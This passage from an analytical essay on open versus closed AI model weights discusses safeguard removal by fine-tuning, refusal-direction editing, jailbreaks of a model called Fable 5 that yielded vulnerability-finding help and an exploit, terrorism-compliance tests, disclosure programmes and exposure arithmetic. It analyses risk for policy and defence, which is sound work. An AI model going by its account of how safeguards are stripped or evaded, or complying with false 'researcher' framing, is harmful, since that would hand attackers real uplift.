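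The retrained model improved a great deal in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the "High" level, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it was one point ahead. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found it about equal to o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. The comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because nobody had retrained R1 or the other open-weight models for the purpose.

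The hacking training achieved little. Without hints, the model failed every simulated network attack, mostly because it managed its time and tools badly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached "High", and OpenAI published the weights.

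This is a much better basis for a decision than counting how often the released version refuses, which was the usual practice. It assumes the safeguards can be removed, so later discoveries about how to remove them don't invalidate the result. Better ways to increase the model's abilities could invalidate it, and an attacker in 2027 will have methods that OpenAI lacked in 2025. Wallace and colleagues also used simple tools and fairly small sets of training problems, and didn't try adding back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

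OpenAI could release gpt-oss because the model was too weak to be very dangerous, and the same test would count against releasing stronger models. Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which is close to OpenAI's definition of "High". Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued, and that safe releases would then require new methods.

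Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. In July, Hadley wrote that he knew of no major release whose developer had published an attempt to remove its own safeguards. He seems to have overlooked OpenAI's study, but his complaint holds for most of the industry.

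### Misuse so far

The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People have changed these published models specifically to cause harm, on a large scale.

The evidence is thinner for language models. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of altered text models without safeguards, including some trained for malicious tasks. These numbers show how easy such models are to get, but not how many users want them for crime and how many merely dislike refusals.

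In CTC Sentinel, Hadley described a test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, that collected nearly 2,500 responses to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models, altered copies that anyone could download from mainstream sites, complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Across all 27 models, compliance was 17 percent when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher. An altered copy therefore helps most when the user is open about a harmful purpose, since someone willing to lie could already get considerable help from ordinary models. Hadley also found no neat divide in safety between open and closed models.

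Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. That count covers all AI tools, so it can't show that altered open-weight models played a part. Hadley expects terrorists to use such models because they tend to choose technology that is cheap, simple and easy to obtain, and because a private copy leaves no account or log with any company. This is plausible, but it is a forecast. Without company logs, investigators may learn about a private copy only if they seize the computer it ran on, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence of safety.

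### What outside researchers gain

Defenders of openness can answer that almost everything known about these weaknesses comes from research on open weights. Kuo and colleagues relied on a 2024 discovery that refusal depends largely on one consistent pattern in a model's internal activity, which nobody could have found by sending text to a closed service. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones.

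The dispute over filtering is an even better example. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code, and fourteen months later another team used them to show that the main result was less secure than it had seemed. If a company had made the same claim about a private model, outsiders would have had to trust the claim or negotiate for access.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that users can retrain closed models too, through fine-tuning services, and cites an attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that needed ten examples and cost less than $0.20. But the company running the retrained model can still screen its answers, so the attack is a stronger reason to run fine-tuning services carefully than to publish weights.

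The research argument is more serious, but much of the work doesn't require the most capable models. Kuo and colleagues used models with at most eight billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately trained models that were not competitive. Developers could therefore support a lot of research by publishing weak models and keeping dangerous ones private. But results on small models don't always carry over to larger ones. Li and colleagues found that their defence worked on a model with one billion weights and failed on one with nine billion. Some questions need large models. A developer could give vetted researchers access to the weights of those models, but it would then decide who gets to check its claims.

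Researchers' findings can help the developer of the next open-weight model filter more thoroughly or train against the latest attacks, but they don't change the copies that people have already downloaded. The discovery about refusal gave attackers an easy way to edit existing models, while the remedy that Kuo and colleagues built on it works only if a developer applies it before release. Closed services may benefit sooner, since their developers can use findings from someone else's open-weight model to improve the safeguards on every request they receive.

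## Whether a broken safeguard can be repaired

A closed service benefits from research like this only if its developer repairs the flaws researchers find. Much of the case for closed weights depends on these repairs, because even Anthropic doesn't expect its safeguards to stop every jailbreak. In June 2026, its model Claude Fable 5 needed a repair within days of launch.

### The suspension of Fable 5

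Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the chronology. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Researchers at Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud service, then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns that week.

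The US government learned of Amazon's findings and on June 12 ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user of both models and left its other models running. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that this followed a Commerce Department review of national security concerns. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

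The people known to have got past Fable 5's safeguards were researchers rather than attackers, and their method was narrow. The model went offline after about three days because of a legal order that Anthropic couldn't apply to foreigners alone, and customers lost access for 19 days while officials reviewed it. Anthropic trained a new classifier during that time but doesn't say when it finished, so the repair took at most 19 days. Attackers had at most about three days to use the flaw in Fable 5, because nobody could exploit it while the model was offline.

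Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. But a senior administration official blamed the export controls on the company's reaction to the problem and spoke of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

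Both could be right, since a company can respond badly to a small flaw. Anthropic also says that the government's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more reserved in a public statement quoted by GovCon Wire, saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The evidence that the flaw was minor is fairly specific, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic.

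### How a developer repairs a closed service

A developer can begin a repair once it learns of the flaw, either from its own monitoring or from somebody's report. The report has to contain enough detail to act on. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not specify the security concern. The company has since said it is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

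Staff then try to reproduce the attack. They need several attempts because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If a jailbreak works 10 percent of the time, five attempts will all fail about 59 percent of the time (0.9^5), so a careless reviewer could dismiss a real flaw. Staff also need to find out what else the method unlocks and whether other models would give the same help anyway.

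The quickest repair is to block the exact text of the jailbreak, but an attacker can get around that by rewording it. Training a classifier on many variations takes longer but can stop a whole family of attacks. Retraining the model is slower still and less dependable. Anthropic chose a new classifier aimed at the behaviour Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

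Anthropic had also left itself some room for error. It sorts security requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk work that defenders also do, such as developing exploits
- low-risk work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find
- harmless work, such as debugging

The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups, but Anthropic also has them block much of the third as a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets a little way past the classifiers may therefore reach only low-risk help. Anthropic says Amazon's technique was this kind of jailbreak. If that is right, the margin gave Anthropic a chance to repair the flaw before anyone could use it to get something dangerous.

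Before switching on a new classifier, the developer has to check how much legitimate work it would block. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day and 100 that use the new jailbreak. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless requests would block 99 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests a day. Anthropic's new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which the company accepted but promised to reduce.

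Deploying a fix is the easy part for a developer that runs the model itself, because the developer only has to change the software on its own servers. It can take longer when other companies also sell access to the model. When Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1, Anthropic was still working to restore it on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### Reports, bounties and severity

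Developers can repair only the flaws they know about, and many make it hard for outsiders to report new ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he has an interest in how they treat testers but knows the process well.

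Both companies pay bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades each report by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing flaws without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. It is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

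In software security, people who find a flaw usually keep it from the public for a few months while the developer repairs it, but they can still privately warn others who are affected. An indefinite ban on disclosure also protects the company's reputation and hides how long repairs take.

After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a separate programme, with much looser rules, for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other developers, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, which may put off people who could sell a good jailbreak elsewhere.

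Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either have no programme for reporting security flaws or exclude jailbreaks from it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also suggest that developers may stay silent because a written record of a known flaw could help somebody sue them.

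A closed service can leave a known flaw unfixed, much as DeepSeek left a public jailbreak working on its own service from one model to the next. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards alongside its leaderboard, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that competing developers already use every defence in the standard. The companies whose safeguards were broken for less than $300 therefore didn't need new research to meet it.

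Even a willing developer has to decide which reports to handle first. Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers add up scores on four questions:

| Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| How much ability does the attacker gain? | Help well beyond what existing tools and models offer |
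| How many tasks does it work on? | Many kinds of target or attack |
| How easily can someone use it? | Success within a try or two, with little skill at prompting |
| How easily can someone obtain it? | Public availability |

If a jailbreak gives the attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, it rates 0 whatever the other answers are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without any repair, because other tools can now find the same flaw. Its rating can also rise quickly, since a method gets the lowest score on the last question while one trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and the highest once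 somebody posts it online.

Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer cannot soon repair the flaw, so the scale accounts for how repairable a flaw is as well as what it unlocks.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. These criteria closely resemble the first three questions in Anthropic's draft. A shared scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe what Amazon had found. But grading a jailbreak doesn't repair the safeguard, and the grade still depends on who assigns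 it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers, who like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, now grade their own failures.

Developers can also repair flaws in their own models that outsiders first found in another developer's. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* states that members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, and its *Progress Update* reports that they have since shared collections of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use this exchange. They also propose an independent clearing house that would pass each report to every affected developer and publish how long each one takes to fix its flaws. Without such figures, outsiders have little way to judge how well developers repair broken safeguards, and the ability to repair them is one of the main arguments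 for closed weights.

### Why nobody can repair a downloaded copy

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, it could still have trained the same classifier in response to Amazon's findings, but attackers would not have installed it. The export order would also have failed, because foreigners who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

The developer may not even know whom to warn. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that people all over the world can download open models anonymously.

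If a developer offers a model only as a service and underestimates its danger, it can still restrict the model, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5's coding requests, or switch it off, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

Permanence also has benefits. Zingg and colleagues count it in favour of open weights that nobody can withdraw a model from people who have the hardware to run it. Fable 5's customers lacked this protection, and lost the model on a Friday evening because of a dispute between its developer and the government. A hospital or a foreign ministry might reasonably prefer a weaker model that nobody can switch off. But the developer of such a model could not cut off an attacker either, and so far no one has found a way to publish weights that protects legitimate users' access without also protecting attackers' access.

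If closed weights leak, the developer can no longer repair the safeguards on the leaked copies, just as with open weights. The programmer antirez argues that even the most closely held models are only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and bad intentions could put everyone back in the situation of open models. He is right about what would follow a leak, but until one happens, a developer that keeps its weights private can still repair its safeguards. Publishing the weights gives up control of the copies at once.

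### How long a service stays exposed

An invented example shows how much the speed of repair matters. Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak 90 days after launch, the developer repairs it in *r* days, and someone finds another 90 days after each repair. Each cycle lasts 90 + *r* days, and the service is exposed for *r* of them, so the long-run share of time it is exposed is *r* ÷ (90 + *r*).

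| Time to repair each break | Days exposed in the first year | Share of time exposed in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 9 | 3 percent |
| 19 days | 57 | 17 percent |
| Never, as with a downloaded copy | 275 | Approaches 100 percent |

The last row understates the downloaded copy's exposure, because people already know how to remove the refusals of most open-weight models and needn't wait 90 days for a jailbreak. The 19-day row doesn't describe Fable 5, which was offline during its 19 days and whose known flaw was not universal. Switching off a model during a repair prevents exposure but also leaves customers without service, so few companies would do it for a minor flaw.

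The quality of a repair can matter as much as its speed. If the developer takes 19 days but blocks a whole family of jailbreaks, so that the next one takes 180 days to appear instead of 90, the service is exposed about 10 percent of the time instead of 17. If the developer takes only three days but attackers get around the repair in a week, the service is exposed 30 percent of the time.

The example also assumes that the developer learns of each jailbreak on the day somebody finds it, but criminals and terrorists have no reason to report theirs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains members in jailbreaking. They also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although the model had withstood all of FAR.AI's prepared attacks. A model that does well in testing may therefore still have undiscovered jailbreaks.

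Suppose attackers use each jailbreak for 60 days before the developer notices. With a three-day repair, the service is exposed for 63 days out of every 153, or 41 percent of the time. With a 19-day repair, it is exposed 47 percent of the time. A faster repair hardly helps in this case, and the developer would gain much more from better monitoring or from giving honest researchers a reason to report what they find.

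A safeguard that is broken 3 percent of the time may allow more than 3 percent of the harm that a permanently broken one would. An attacker with a prepared list of questions might need a working jailbreak for only one evening, so a three-day window is long enough. The attacker keeps the answers even after a repair stops others from using the method.
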